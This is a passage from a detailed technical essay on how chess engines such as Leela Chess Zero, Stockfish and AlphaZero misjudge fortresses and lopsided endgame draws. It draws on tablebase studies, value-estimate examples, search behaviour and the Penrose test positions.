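The network may simply have seen few draws in training, which would explain the gap just as well. If draws are rare in KQkr, they may also have been rare in the training games. The number of correct moves matters too. Many won positions have several winning moves, while a defender may have only one move that holds the draw, so even a player choosing at random could do worse in the draws. Haque doesn't report how many correct moves the positions had or how often a random choice would have been right. Without such a baseline, the difference between 2.01% and 0.15% doesn't show that the network understands draws less well than wins.

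The results rule out the crudest version of the material proxy, at least for the policy. Most moves in these endings capture nothing, so a piece count scores them equally, but the raw policy still held 98% of the KQkr draws. Its success in KRkr is weaker evidence, because winning with rook against rook generally requires mating or winning the other rook, and a network that only maximized material would also find many of those wins.

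With search, draws became harder relative to wins in the two endings with the largest difference in error rates. In the KQRkq sample, the error rate in draws was 4.6 times that in wins under raw policy and nearly ten times with 1,600 simulations (0.105% against 0.011%). In KQkr, the ratio rose from 13 to about 21 with 400 simulations, although only 46 mistakes were left by then. Search relies on the value estimates, so this may mean that they are less helpful in lopsided draws. But wins may also be easier to confirm, because the search can reach a mate or an obviously won position, whereas a successful defence often continues without a clear end.

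### Decision depth and rare positions

The researchers also sorted the positions by what they call decision depth, to find out what made a position difficult. For a win, this is the depth to mate. For a draw in which some moves lose, it is the longest depth to mate among the losing moves. In an example from the thesis, Black can draw but has three losing moves, which allow mate in 15, 15 and 17 single moves, so the decision depth is 17. Decision depth roughly measures how far ahead a player would have to look to tell right moves from wrong ones by calculation alone.

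The number of tablebase positions at each decision depth affected the raw policy's error rate more than the depth itself. The error rate was low at depths with many positions and higher at those with few, even at shallow depths where the right move should be easy to calculate. The researchers found this in all six four-piece endings and again in KQRkq.

The distance to mate can have little effect on the policy's accuracy. In the longest win in KQRkq, mate is 131 single moves away. White is in check and has four king moves, of which two win, one draws and one loses. Leela's raw policy chose one of the winning moves, and search kept to it throughout.

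With 400 simulations, the number of positions at a depth no longer mattered. Search corrected nearly all the shallow mistakes, and most of the remaining mistakes were at greater depths. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later summary of the work by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports that a small search removes every error at decision depths below 35. The thesis is more cautious and mentions some shallow mistakes that remained in KQkq and KPkq.

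The result for the raw policy fits the missing-experience explanation, because a network should learn common kinds of position better than rare ones. However, the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. A tablebase includes every legal arrangement of the pieces, whereas games reach only those that sensible play leads to, so a depth that is rare in the tablebase may be fairly common in games, or the reverse. Haque lists counting the training positions at each depth as future work.

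Chance probably doesn't explain the pattern. Percentages from small groups are less reliable, but they should come out too low about as often as too high. A more serious possibility is that positions at rare depths are unusual in other ways that make them difficult, however often they appeared in training. A count of the training games would also help here. If a lack of training examples causes the errors, the error rate should follow the number of training examples more closely than the number of tablebase positions.

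### What a test of moves leaves out

These results are weak evidence about the value network, because the test scored moves rather than value estimates. Raw policy chooses moves without using the value estimate. Search does use it, but mainly to compare moves. If Leela overestimated the position after every possible move by 0.5, the comparisons would be unchanged and it would usually play the same move.

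This matters most for the stronger side in a fortress. Suppose White has an extra queen but can't make progress, and Leela evaluates the position at +0.9 for White. Any move that doesn't lose keeps the draw, so the tablebase would mark Leela's choice as correct. Leela could keep evaluating the position as winning, shuffle its queen for fifty moves and still get a perfect score. A defending engine that wrongly evaluated the position as lost would also score perfectly if it played the moves that hold the draw.

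The test left out many fortresses because the researchers removed every position in which all moves have the same result, which is often true of the most secure fortresses. In KPk, White can't lose to a bare king, so in any drawn position with White to move, all of White's moves draw. The filter therefore removed all of these positions. The researchers also excluded lost positions, which left 8,596 KPk positions out of 165,676 by Kryukov's count.

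The filter had a much smaller effect in KQkq and KRkr. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) counted the draws in these endings without the filter in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, and a comparison with the earlier totals suggests that the filter had removed only about 13% of them.

The choice of endings also excluded the corner fortress with the wrong rook's pawn, which has three pieces against one, because the researchers tested no four-piece endings of that type. They left out endings such as KRkn, KQkb and KQkn, in which the weaker side never wins. In KRkn, 71.8% of all positions are draws. Concentrating on endings that either side could win was reasonable for measuring how well Leela plays, but endings in which one side can at best draw are a natural place to look for fortresses.

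The test would still catch some mistakes that involve a fortress. The tablebase would show a win becoming a draw if Leela let the opponent reach a fortress, and a draw becoming a loss if Leela left a fortress it was defending. However, the study doesn't sort the mistakes by type, so the totals don't show how many involved a fortress and how many came from a stalemate or an overlooked capture.

Researchers could use the same tablebases to test the value network directly. They would record its value estimate for every drawn position, including those in which all moves draw, and see how the estimates vary with the difference in material. Estimates near 0 at every level of material would be strong evidence against the material proxy. Estimates that rose steadily with the stronger side's material advantage would make the proxy more plausible, though researchers would still have to compare them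 with self-play results. Haque suggests examining the accuracy of the value estimates more closely as another extension of the work.

The existing results give indirect evidence of misleading value estimates. In 19 four-piece positions and 27 from the KQRkq sample, the raw policy chose a correct move, but searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose a wrong one. In the examples that Haque examined closely, misleading value estimates had led the search away from the right move. These positions are a tiny fraction of the total, but such estimates may be more common, since an estimate can be badly wrong without changing the move.

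### Newer networks

The strong network dates from 2021, and Leela has had several generations of networks since then. Sadmine and colleagues compared version 0.29 of Leela with Stockfish, but they matched the two engines at a rating of 2850, so their results don't show how the best networks of 2023 would have done.

Leela's developers later moved to transformers, the type of network also used in language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of these, BT4, and describes its raw policy as strong enough to play at grandmaster level. The paper tests the policy on 85,000 forced-mate puzzles, with mates in one to five moves. Every puzzle is a win, so the test can't show how BT4 handles a draw, and it again measures moves rather than value estimates. There seems to be no published test of BT4 on complete endgame tablebases. Leela's current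 networks may well have lower error rates than those measured in 2021, particularly for raw policy, but it isn't known whether the gap between rare and common results has narrowed.

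## Three endings in which Leela's value estimate misleads it

The Alberta test scored only Leela's moves, but Haque also gives the strong network's value estimates for a few positions that Leela misplayed. The estimates for two of the positions below can be compared with the tablebase, and the third position shows how value estimates guide a long search. White can win in all three, but Leela chooses a drawing move whether it runs 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations.

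### A pawn against a rook

White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which gives check. White must move the king, and Haque gives the network's output for three of the four legal moves. (In chess notation, Kc3 means that the king goes to c3, c8=Q that a pawn reaches c8 and becomes a queen, x a capture and + a check.)

| White's move | Policy | Value estimate for White | Perfect-play result |
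|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | 0.3229 | 0.9144 | draw |
| Kd3 | 0.2838 | 0.8501 | win |
| Kd5 | 0.2776 | 0.3855 | win |

The drawing move has the highest policy probability and the highest value estimate. Its value estimate is 0.91 too high, while the estimate for Kd5 is 0.61 too low.

The thesis gives the tablebase result for Kc3 without the moves behind it, but the defence is short enough to follow on a board:

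1. After Kc3, Black plays Rb6. The rook threatens to go to c6 and win the pawn, so White has to promote at once.
2. White plays c8=Q, and Black replies Rc6+, attacking the king and the queen together.
3. If the white king steps aside, Black takes the queen and wins. White therefore plays Qxc6, and Black has no legal move. The queen covers a4, a6, b5 and b6, the white king covers b4, and nothing attacks the black king on a5, so it is stalemate.

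Promoting to a rook avoids the stalemate but leaves a level ending with a rook each. With the king on d3 instead of c3, the trick fails because b4 is free and Black still has a move after losing the rook. Chess players have known this kind of defence since at least 1895, when a Glasgow newspaper column published it in what became the Saavedra position, one of the most famous endgame studies. (White wins the study by promoting to a rook, which there threatens mate.)

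White is four points behind in material, so a piece count would favour Black after every move. The average result in this ending would also favour Black, who wins 77.5% of all KPkr positions while White wins 9.1%. The network still gave White 0.9144, so it wasn't just counting pieces. Counting pieces also can't explain why its estimates for Kd3 and Kd5 differ by 0.46, since both moves win and leave the same material.

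A subtler version of the material proxy could still explain the error. White is about to get a queen, and a queen usually beats a rook, so a network that counted the material likely to be on the board a move later would rate White highly after Kc3 and miss the stalemate. A network that had learned that such pawns usually win, but had seen too few exceptions, would make the same mistake.

Search was slow to correct the mistake. The average value for Kc3 stayed highest for 6,000 simulations, and Leela switched to a winning move only at about 12,000. Part of the delay occurred because Leela plays the move with the most visits. Kc3 had collected most of the visits by the time the average for Kd3 caught up, so Kd3 needed thousands more visits to overtake it.

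It is still surprising that such a short defence took so long to affect Leela's value estimate. Averaging may be the cause, although Haque doesn't report how the visits were divided among Black's replies. If 40% of the simulations after Kc3 went to Rb6 and scored 0, while the other 60% went to losing replies and scored +0.95, the average would still be +0.57, even though Black can force a draw. Earlier studies found a similar weakness in Monte Carlo tree search, which tends to misjudge chess positions where the opponent has a short forced win. They call these positions shallow traps.

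### A pawn race

White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Each pawn needs five moves to promote. If White plays d4 immediately, White promotes first and wins. If White plays Kb3 instead, Black promotes first and the game is a draw.

After d4 both pawns advance and promote: g5, d5 g4, d6 g3, d7 g2, d8=Q g1=Q. Each side now has a queen, but it is White's turn. Qd3+ drives the black king to c1, Qc3+ drives it to d1, and Qa1+ attacks it along the first rank. The black queen is behind the king on that rank, so White captures the queen when the king moves.

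The policy gave the winning move, d4, a slightly higher probability than the drawing move, Kb3 (0.3563 against 0.348), but the value estimate for d4 was lower (0.1053 against 0.1457). Search went wrong because of this 0.04 difference in value. The estimate for d4 was 0.89 too low, but if the network had underrated both moves by that amount, it would still have ranked d4 well ahead.

The estimates along the winning line start close to 0 and pass 0.99 only near the end. The position after Qa1+, 15 single moves from the start, gets 0.9934. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reached such positions and the average estimate for d4 jumped. Leela played d4 from 2,700 simulations on.

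These estimates fit the material proxy better than those in the rook ending. Material stays level throughout the race, with a pawn each and then a queen each, and the network evaluates the position as roughly a draw. But material is also level just after Qa1+, when the estimate is already 0.9934, so the network can detect that a queen is about to be lost. It may also have learned that endings with a queen each are usually drawn, as 57.8% of all KQkq positions are.

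### A winning move abandoned after 36 simulations

The third position comes from the five-piece ending KQRkq. White has a king on d5, a queen on g1 and a rook on e7, and Black has a king on a8 and a queen on f5, which gives check. White has five legal moves. Re5 and Kd4 win, with mate at most 43 single moves away under best play, while Kc4, Kc6 and Kd6 draw.

In this position, the winning move Re5 has the highest policy probability and the highest value estimate, so Leela chooses it at first and would still play it after 20 simulations. After 36 simulations, the drawing move Kd6 has a higher average value than Re5, and it is still ahead of Re5 at 400, 800 and 1,600. Another drawing move, Kc6, has the most visits from 3,753 simulations to 80,187. After that, Leela chooses a different winning move, Kd4.

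All five moves leave White a rook ahead, so a piece count would score them equally and couldn't have led the search from Re5 to Kd6. A network that rated almost any position with an extra rook as winning might give the search very little help in choosing between moves, but the thesis doesn't report estimates from deep enough in the tree to check this.

In a serious game, these mistakes would hardly matter, because 80,187 simulations take only about 1.3 seconds at AlphaZero's match speed. They matter more in training, where the searches are much smaller.

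### Why search ends up following the value estimate

Search ranks moves by their average value Q plus the bonus U. The policy enters only through U, which in AlphaZero is essentially

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all the moves, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

In the pawn race, the policy preferred d4 by only 0.0083. If c is 2 and each move has had one visit, the bonus for d4 is about 0.01 larger than the bonus for Kb3. The value estimates favoured Kb3 by 0.04, so they outweighed the policy almost from the start.

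A strong policy preference also loses its influence as the search grows. Each visit to a move reduces its bonus, so the search tends to even out Q + U across the moves, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out. Setting Q + U to the same number u for every move, and ignoring the 1 in the formula, gives each move's share of the visits:

n / N = (c / √N) × P / (u - Q)

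The shares must add up to 1, so as N grows and c/√N shrinks, u has to fall towards the highest Q. The move with the highest Q then takes nearly all the visits, whatever its policy probability, provided it isn't zero. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) describes the same behaviour as a trade-off. The search approximately maximises the average value of its moves minus a penalty for departing from the policy, and the penalty carries less weight as the number of simulations rises.

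The formula shows what would happen in the rook ending if the averages stayed fixed at the network's first estimates. These shares assume c = 2 and leave out the fourth legal move:

| Simulations | Kc3 (draws) | Kd3 (wins) | Kd5 (wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| 80 | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| 800 | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

More search makes the choice more lopsided but no more accurate, because the extra simulations add no new information. Roughly the same thing happens when the network makes the same mistake throughout a part of the tree. In Leela's actual search, the average value for Kd3 improved as the search went deeper, which is why the engine eventually recovered.

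Two queen endings from the thesis show how much Leela's choice of move depends on its value estimates for later positions. In one, the policy slightly preferred a drawing check to a winning one, but the value estimates were 0.0067 for the drawing check and 0.3477 for the winning one, and the search found the win within a few simulations. In the other, the value estimates slightly favoured a drawing king move, at 0.2834 against 0.2707 for the winning one. Leela chose the drawing move with 400 simulations but the winning one with 800, because the estimates further along the winning line were better.

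More search can make a choice worse even when every value estimate is right. Researchers in the 1980s found artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions, an effect they called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) looks for this effect in search that averages its evaluations. In the paper's games, every position is a win or a loss. When the player to move can win, one move is sure to keep the win, and each of the others has a fixed probability of losing it.

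Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that in games where every alternative to the winning move loses, a larger search can do worse even with a perfect evaluation. Many moves down the tree, the mix of won and lost positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so averaging over them hides the difference. The proof has limited relevance to Leela because it requires an exploration constant of about 17,000 for 1,600 simulations, whereas chess engines use values of around 1 or 2. The games also have no draws, and the search has no policy to guide it. But the effect also appears in their experiments on a range of these games. They also estimate that in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move change the result.

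This makes the KQRkq position weaker evidence about the value network than the other two. Haque attributes search errors of this kind to the value estimates, which is plausible, but averaging may have contributed. In the rook ending and the pawn race, the estimates are already wrong before any search begins.

Wrong estimates could also reinforce themselves. In the pawn race, a training search of 800 simulations would favour Kb3, so training would shift the policy towards that move. Leela would then play d4 less often, and the value network would be trained on fewer games showing that d4 wins. Haque didn't test whether this happens, but it is one way a lack of experience could persist through millions of games.

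### How typical the three positions are

Haque picked these positions because they were interesting, so they can't show how often the value network is wrong, or whether it usually errs in favour of the side with more material. The rook ending alone is enough to reject the claim that the estimates simply follow the pieces on the board, but showing that the network usually tracks winning would take a much larger test.

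The thesis lists all 46 positions where search overruled a correct raw policy, but some are near copies of each other, so the list contains fewer than 46 separate mistakes. The pawn race appears a second time with the black pawn on g6 instead of g7, and the two versions become identical after d4 g5. The only two KPkr positions on the list both have a white pawn on c7 and a black king on a5. In one, the white king is on d4 and the black rook is on b4, so Kc3, Kd3 and Kd5 lead to the same three positions as in the rook ending above.

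In 20 of the 27 KQRkq positions on the list, Black is to move and has only a queen against a queen and rook. Most of these are presumably draws in which the search chose a losing move. About two-thirds of all Leela's mistakes in the KQRkq sample with 1,600 simulations were in draws, so one would expect about 18 of the 27 to be draws as well. The count of 20 is therefore little evidence that value estimates are especially misleading for a defender with less material.

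The comparison with the tablebase also doesn't rule out the training target as a cause of the errors. An estimate of 0.9144 after Kc3 could be a fair forecast if Leela, playing Black, usually missed Rb6 in its training games. Self-play games from this position would show whether the forecast was fair, but Haque doesn't report any. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) describes a trial in which the developers replaced the results of some training games with tablebase results, but Haque doesn't say whether the 2021 network was trained this way. If it was, the labels for these endings were exact, and imperfect self-play would be a much less likely cause of the errors.

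Leela's current networks may no longer make these mistakes, and running them on the same positions would be a quick way to find out.

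## Stockfish and Leela compared on lopsided draws

The three positions above show that Leela's value estimates can be badly wrong, but not how often its play suffers when one side has much more material. A 2023 comparison by Sadmine and colleagues gives error rates for both Stockfish and Leela in ten endings with unequal material. Across all ten, both engines made mistakes more often in draws than in wins, which is consistent with using material as a proxy for winning. However, mistakes did not become more common as the material difference grew, and uncertainty about Stockfish's settings makes its figures hard to interpret.

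### What the researchers tested

Sadmine and colleagues used the method of the 2021 study of Leela, checking each move against a tablebase. They tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29.0 on every position that wasn't lost in four three-piece and seven four-piece endings. They added a random 1% sample of six five-piece endings in which Black has a lone pawn against two white pieces. They set the half-move counter to 0 throughout. Each engine first chose its moves without search, then with a 400-node search in a few sets of positions.

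Unlike the 2021 study, this one kept positions in which every move has the same result. The engines scored perfectly in the 52,234 KBk positions, for example, but only because neither side can lose. Such positions also lower the error rates for draws in other endings, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

The table gives the error rates without search in the ten endings with unequal material. The second column is White's lead in conventional points.

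| Ending | White's lead | Stockfish, draws | Leela, draws | Stockfish, wins | Leela, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkr | 4 | 9.6% | 4.6% | 0.96% | 0.8% |
| KRkp | 4 | 4.12% | 3.14% | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| KBNkp | 5 | 7.5% | 3.55% | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| KQkb | 6 | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| KRBkp | 7 | 1.35% | 1.16% | 0.92% | 1.29% |
| KRNkp | 7 | 1.77% | 2.19% | 1.49% | 1.78% |
| KQkp | 8 | 1.47% | 0.94% | 0.46% | 0.82% |
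| KQBkp | 11 | 0.08% | 0.62% | 0.4% | 1.14% |
| KQNkp | 11 | 0.19% | 0.78% | 0.62% | 1.04% |
| KQRkp | 13 | 0.54% | 3.44% | 0.26% | 1.14% |

Draws were harder than wins for Stockfish in eight of the ten endings and for Leela in six. The paper itself concludes that draws are easier than wins for Leela, because over all the endings it made mistakes in 1.07% of draws and 1.32% of wins. But more than half of those draws come from KQkq and KRkr, where material is level. In the ten lopsided endings alone, Leela made mistakes in about 1.9% of draws and 1.4% of wins, and Stockfish in 2.7% and 1.4%. (These averages depend on the mix of endings, and the five-piece samples count for less than full tables would.)

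### Whose mistakes these are

A losing move in a drawn position means something different for each side.

The side with less material can err by failing to hold the draw. Some draws in KQkp are true fortresses. With a black pawn on a2, the black king next to it and the white king far away, the queen can't make progress, because driving the black king into the corner at a1 leaves it stalemated. Black can still lose by moving the king to the wrong square. An engine that followed material might well make that mistake, since it would score every move as about equally lost.

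The side with more material makes a mistake if it turns a draw into a loss. As in the 2021 test, shuffling its pieces would not count as a mistake. In KRkp, White sometimes has to give up the rook for a pawn that is about to promote. An engine that judged positions by material might keep the rook too long and then face a queen.

Sadmine and colleagues don't separate the mistakes by side, and KQkb is the only one of their endgames where one can tell which side made them. The queen's side can't lose to a lone bishop, so every mistake in a drawn position belongs to the side with the bishop. Those mistakes were rare, at 0.38% for Stockfish and 0.24% for Leela, but these rates also count drawn positions where the queen's side is to move and can't make a mistake.

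The figures for wins also combine different kinds of positions. They cover any position that the player to move can win, so the KQkr figures include positions in which Black can win by taking an undefended queen with the rook.

### Do mistakes increase with the material lead?

If an engine's estimates follow material, it should rate drawn positions closer to wins as the material lead grows, and it should make more mistakes in them.

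Stockfish's error rate in draws instead tended to fall as the lead grew. Its three highest rates were in endings with a lead of only four or five points, and its two lowest were in KQBkp and KQNkp, where White is eleven points ahead. The rank correlation between lead and error rate, which would be +1 if the rate always rose with the lead and -1 if it always fell, is about -0.77 for Stockfish and -0.43 for Leela. Ten endings are a small sample, but neither engine shows the predicted rise. High error rates also don't require a difference in material. In KPkp, where each side has a pawn, Stockfish went wrong in 3.38% of draws, a higher rate than in seven of the ten lopsided endings.

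The KQkr results fit the material proxy best. Stockfish's error rate was ten times as high in draws as in wins, and Leela's was nearly six times as high. The KQRkp results fit it partly. Leela's error rate was three times as high in draws as in wins and Stockfish's was twice as high, but Stockfish made few mistakes in this endgame.

The falling error rates are weaker evidence against the proxy than they look, because an engine that only counted pieces might find many of the draws with the largest leads. In KQBkp, Black can often draw by promoting the pawn at once, since a queen usually draws against a queen and bishop. Promotion gains eight points, so an engine that counted pieces would favour it too. In KQRkp, promotion is less often enough, because a queen and rook usually beat a queen, and Black then also needs a resource such as a series of checks or a stalemate. Both engines' error rates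 in draws were five to six times as high in KQRkp as in KQBkp, as one would expect if fewer of the draws could be found simply by promoting. A proper test of the proxy would have to separate the draws in which the right move wins material from those in which it doesn't.

Lack of experience explains part of the table. Draws make up only 3% of the tested KQRkp positions and 5% of those in KQkr, the lowest shares of the ten endings, and Leela's error rate in draws was highest relative to wins in these two. But draws are the less common result in all ten endings, and Leela still made fewer mistakes in draws than in wins in four of them. In 2021 the less common result was nearly always the harder one, but that pattern is much less regular here. The draws in which no move can be a mistake may account for some of this.

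### The last pawn under attack

In the eight endings where Black has only a pawn, Sadmine and colleagues also compared won positions in which the pawn was under attack with those in which it was safe. They expected few mistakes when the pawn was under attack, since a human player would usually take it.

The surprising result was KQRkp. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of those that it played correctly. Converted into error rates, the figures for the two engines are:

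| KQRkp wins | Pawn attacked | Pawn safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.39% | 0.08% |
| Leela | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Stockfish was thus about five times as likely to spoil a win when the pawn was under attack, although such mistakes remained rare.

A preference for capturing material could produce this result through stalemate. Suppose White has a king on e2, a queen on c7 and a rook on h1, and Black has a king on a8 and a pawn on h4. The rook can mate at once by going to a1. If it takes the pawn instead, it removes the only Black piece that can move, and the game is drawn by stalemate. A program that counted pieces would prefer the capture to any quiet move. But Stockfish may equally have failed to take pawns it should have taken, which would count against the material proxy. The paper doesn't report which moves Stockfish played.

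KQRkp is also an exception. In six of the other seven endings, the pawn was under attack less often in Stockfish's mistakes than in its correct moves, and in KBNkp the shares were nearly equal (30.7% and 29.07%). The paper also calls the shares in KQBkp and KQNkp very high, but they only reflect how often the pawn is under attack in those endings overall.

In all eight endings, a smaller share of Leela's mistakes than of Stockfish's came when the last pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish in these positions, but in five of the eight endings it did not make fewer. In KQRkp, Leela spoiled about 5,400 wins with the pawn under attack, and Stockfish about 2,100.

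### Stockfish's moves without search

Leela's moves without search came from its policy. The paper also reports results for a Stockfish "policy", but Stockfish's network evaluates positions and doesn't give probabilities for moves. The researchers don't explain how they chose Stockfish's moves. They may have had the network evaluate the position after each legal move and taken the best, or they may have run the shallowest possible search.

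Either way, Stockfish's choice depended on evaluations, whereas Leela's didn't use its value estimate at all, so the comparison between the engines is uneven. Stockfish's mistakes are therefore more relevant to the material proxy, since they reflect which positions its evaluation scores higher.

Some of those evaluations may not have come from a neural network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish's developers removed the old handwritten evaluation in version 16, in June 2023. Version 15.1 still contained it. If it was used in the test, some errors that look like a learned preference for material may come from its handwritten piece values. In Stockfish's documentation, the developers describe the network's evaluation as "much less tied to material value". They give this as a reason for rescaling the scores so that an advantage of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, but they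 offer no test of it on lopsided draws.

### Weaker moves on purpose

Sadmine and colleagues used an Elo rating of 2850 for both engines to compare them at similar strength, and they describe this as the highest rating available for Stockfish. It can't be Stockfish's real strength, because some lists rate version 15.1 above 4,000, according to the engine's documentation. The number is almost certainly the maximum setting of UCI_Elo, an option that weakens Stockfish's play.

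Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the option works by "intentionally choosing suboptimal moves". The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Stockfish converts the rating into a skill level, where 20 is full strength. Under the formula used at the time, 2850 gives a level of about 18.5.
2. It looks for at least four good moves instead of one.
3. It adds a partly random bonus to the scores of the weaker candidates, which is larger at lower levels, and plays the move with the highest total.

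Stockfish normally makes this choice when the search reaches a depth one greater than the rounded-down skill level, which would be 19 here. If it hasn't made the choice by the end of the search, it makes it then, according to code quoted by Macůrek (2026) in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817*, so even a very short search is weakened.

The same code scales the random part of the bonus by the gap between the best and worst candidates, up to the value of one pawn. At a level as high as 18.5, the option should therefore seldom make Stockfish give away a whole rook, so its perfect score in 21,959 won KRk positions doesn't show that the option was off. The option is more likely to change the move when the candidates have similar evaluations. In lopsided draws, an evaluation that followed material would often score a drawing move and a losing one about the same, so the weakening and the material proxy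 would produce mistakes in the same positions.

The weakening may not have been active. UCI_Elo has no effect unless the user also turns on UCI_LimitStrength, which the paper doesn't mention. If that option was on, an unknown share of Stockfish's mistakes came from the weakening, and if it was off, Stockfish played at full strength and the engines weren't matched as intended. Running the same positions twice with a fixed amount of search on one processor thread would probably show which was the case, because the random bonus, if active, should change some of the moves between runs.

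A rating of 2850 would mean little for moves chosen without search, because VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, calibrated the option on whole games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. He also called the link to an outside rating list "a bit weak".

Leela's strength is uncertain too, because the paper doesn't identify the network it used. That network was probably well below Leela's best. In KQkr draws it made mistakes in 4.6% of positions, against 2.01% for the strong network of 2021, even though the 2021 test had excluded positions where no mistake was possible. In KRkr draws the rates were 0.4% and 0.004%, respectively.

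### A small search

The researchers ran the 400-node search on the draws in KQkr, the wins in KRkr, and both the wins and the draws in KRkp. They chose these sets because the engines had differed most there. Search greatly reduced both engines' mistakes and narrowed the gap, but Leela still made fewer mistakes on all four sets.

The same number of nodes takes the two engines very different amounts of time. At the speeds of the AlphaZero match, AlphaZero would search 400 positions in about seven thousandths of a second, and Stockfish in about seven millionths. The node limit therefore handicaps Stockfish much more. Any strength limit would have added to the handicap, because considering four candidate moves leaves less of the search for finding the best one. In games at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, considering four candidates weakened version 15.1 by about 199 Elo points, according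 to Stockfish's *Useful data*.

The search results are therefore weak evidence of how Stockfish would handle these draws in a real game. But many of its mistakes without search appear to have been short-range oversights, since even a tiny search removed them.

Sadmine and colleagues' only figures on evaluations measure how much value a wrong move loses, in hundredths of a pawn. The average was -408 in four-piece positions where only Leela erred and +282 in those where only Stockfish erred. They take this to mean that Leela more accurately judges the positions where it errs. The figures hardly support that, because their signs are opposite without explanation and the standard deviations, 1,739 and 1,476, are more than four times the averages. Neither figure shows whether an engine overrates the side with more material.

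### Later versions

These error rates may not apply to current engines. Since version 16, Stockfish has used only neural networks for its evaluation, which makes its errors somewhat easier to interpret. The Alberta group's later summary of its work, by Haque and colleagues, doesn't update the comparison because its chess results come from an older version of Leela, 0.27.

A repeat with a current Stockfish would have to leave the strength options off. Later versions convert the rating differently, and 2850 now gives a skill level of about 11 instead of 18.5, so the 2023 setting would weaken the engine much more than it did then. Macůrek reports that, until a fix in July 2026, limiting Stockfish's strength with tablebases loaded could also make it crash or return an illegal move.

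## The Penrose positions: AlphaZero before and after practice

The tests of Leela and Stockfish mainly scored moves, so they gave only indirect evidence about evaluations. In 2023 Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored AlphaZero's evaluations directly, on 53 mostly locked positions. AlphaZero misjudged most of the positions at first, but judged nearly all of them correctly after playing practice games from them. When it practiced on other locked positions instead, it still misjudged almost every version of the most famous one.

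### The 2017 position

The mathematician Roger Penrose has long argued that human thought can't be reduced to computation. In March 2017 his newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position it had designed to defeat computers but not people. The institute hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers.

White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, b4, c5, b6 and a7. It is White's turn. Black is 29 points ahead, but White can hold the draw without difficulty:

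1. Only Black's bishops can move. The queen, the rooks and the pawns block one another or run into White's pawns, and the black king can't go to b7 because the pawn on c6 covers that square.
2. All three bishops move on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them.
3. The white king is safe from check on the light squares, and it can keep stepping diagonally from one to another. White therefore never has to move a pawn.

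After fifty such moves White can claim a draw. White can lose only by taking one of the rooks or advancing the pawn on c6, since either would let Black's pieces out. This argument is more secure than most about fortresses because the colours of the squares rule out all of Black's attempts at once, so there is no need to list them.

White can't force a win either. In Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), Penrose explains that Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king can't capture them. The institute had suggested that White might trick Black into losing, but ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) found only a line in which Black moves the bishops away and lets the pawn on c6 promote.

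### Conventional engines and the number of bishops

The position misled the engines of the time. ChessBase reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5.01 put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after searching 34 plies. Both figures are close to the material difference of 29, as expected of engines with handwritten piece values.

*On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) reports that these engines nevertheless defended perfectly as White while showing Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead. One forum member, replying to zenpawn in *Penrose Puzzle*, called it a bad test position because all four of White's king moves draw. That is a fair objection if the aim is to test moves, but it is an advantage for testing evaluations, because an engine can't get the right answer by finding one clever move.

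With two of the three bishops removed, Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds, but with only one removed it hadn't found it after a reasonable time. Another reply to zenpawn reports that the engine Komodo also found the draw immediately with two bishops removed.

Zahavy and colleagues later made 16 variations of the position and noted how a web version of Stockfish, not running at full strength, evaluated many of them. The table gives their notes for seven variations, with Black's lead calculated in conventional points:

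| Black's pieces, besides the king, two rooks and five pawns | Black's lead | Did Stockfish see the draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Queen, one bishop | 23 | Yes |
| Queen, two bishops | 26 | No |
| Queen, one bishop, three more pawns | 26 | Yes |
| Queen, one bishop, four more pawns | 27 | No |
| Third rook, one bishop | 19 | Yes |
| Third rook, two bishops | 22 | No |
| Third rook, three bishops | 25 | No |

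The paper suggests that engines misjudge positions above some threshold of material. The notes don't fit a fixed threshold, since Stockfish was right with a material lead of 23, wrong with a lead of 22, and gave different answers in two positions with a lead of 26. The number of bishops fits the results better, since Stockfish identified the draw in three of the four positions with one bishop and in none of the three with more. With a single bishop, Black has far fewer moves, so a search can cover a larger share of them and find that nothing changes.

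Material still seems to determine which side Stockfish favours when it is wrong. In another variation, the researchers gave White enough extra light-squared bishops to put White ahead in material. Stockfish then evaluated the position as winning for White, although it was still a draw. These notes describe one version of Stockfish, from 2023 at the latest. They record its evaluation after a search, so we can't tell from them whether the fault was in its network or the search was too small.

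### The test set

The Penrose set, as Zahavy and colleagues call it, contains four kinds of position:

- 17 are the 2017 position and its variations.
- 12 are a second position by Penrose and its variations.
- 18 are blocked positions that the researchers composed, in six groups.
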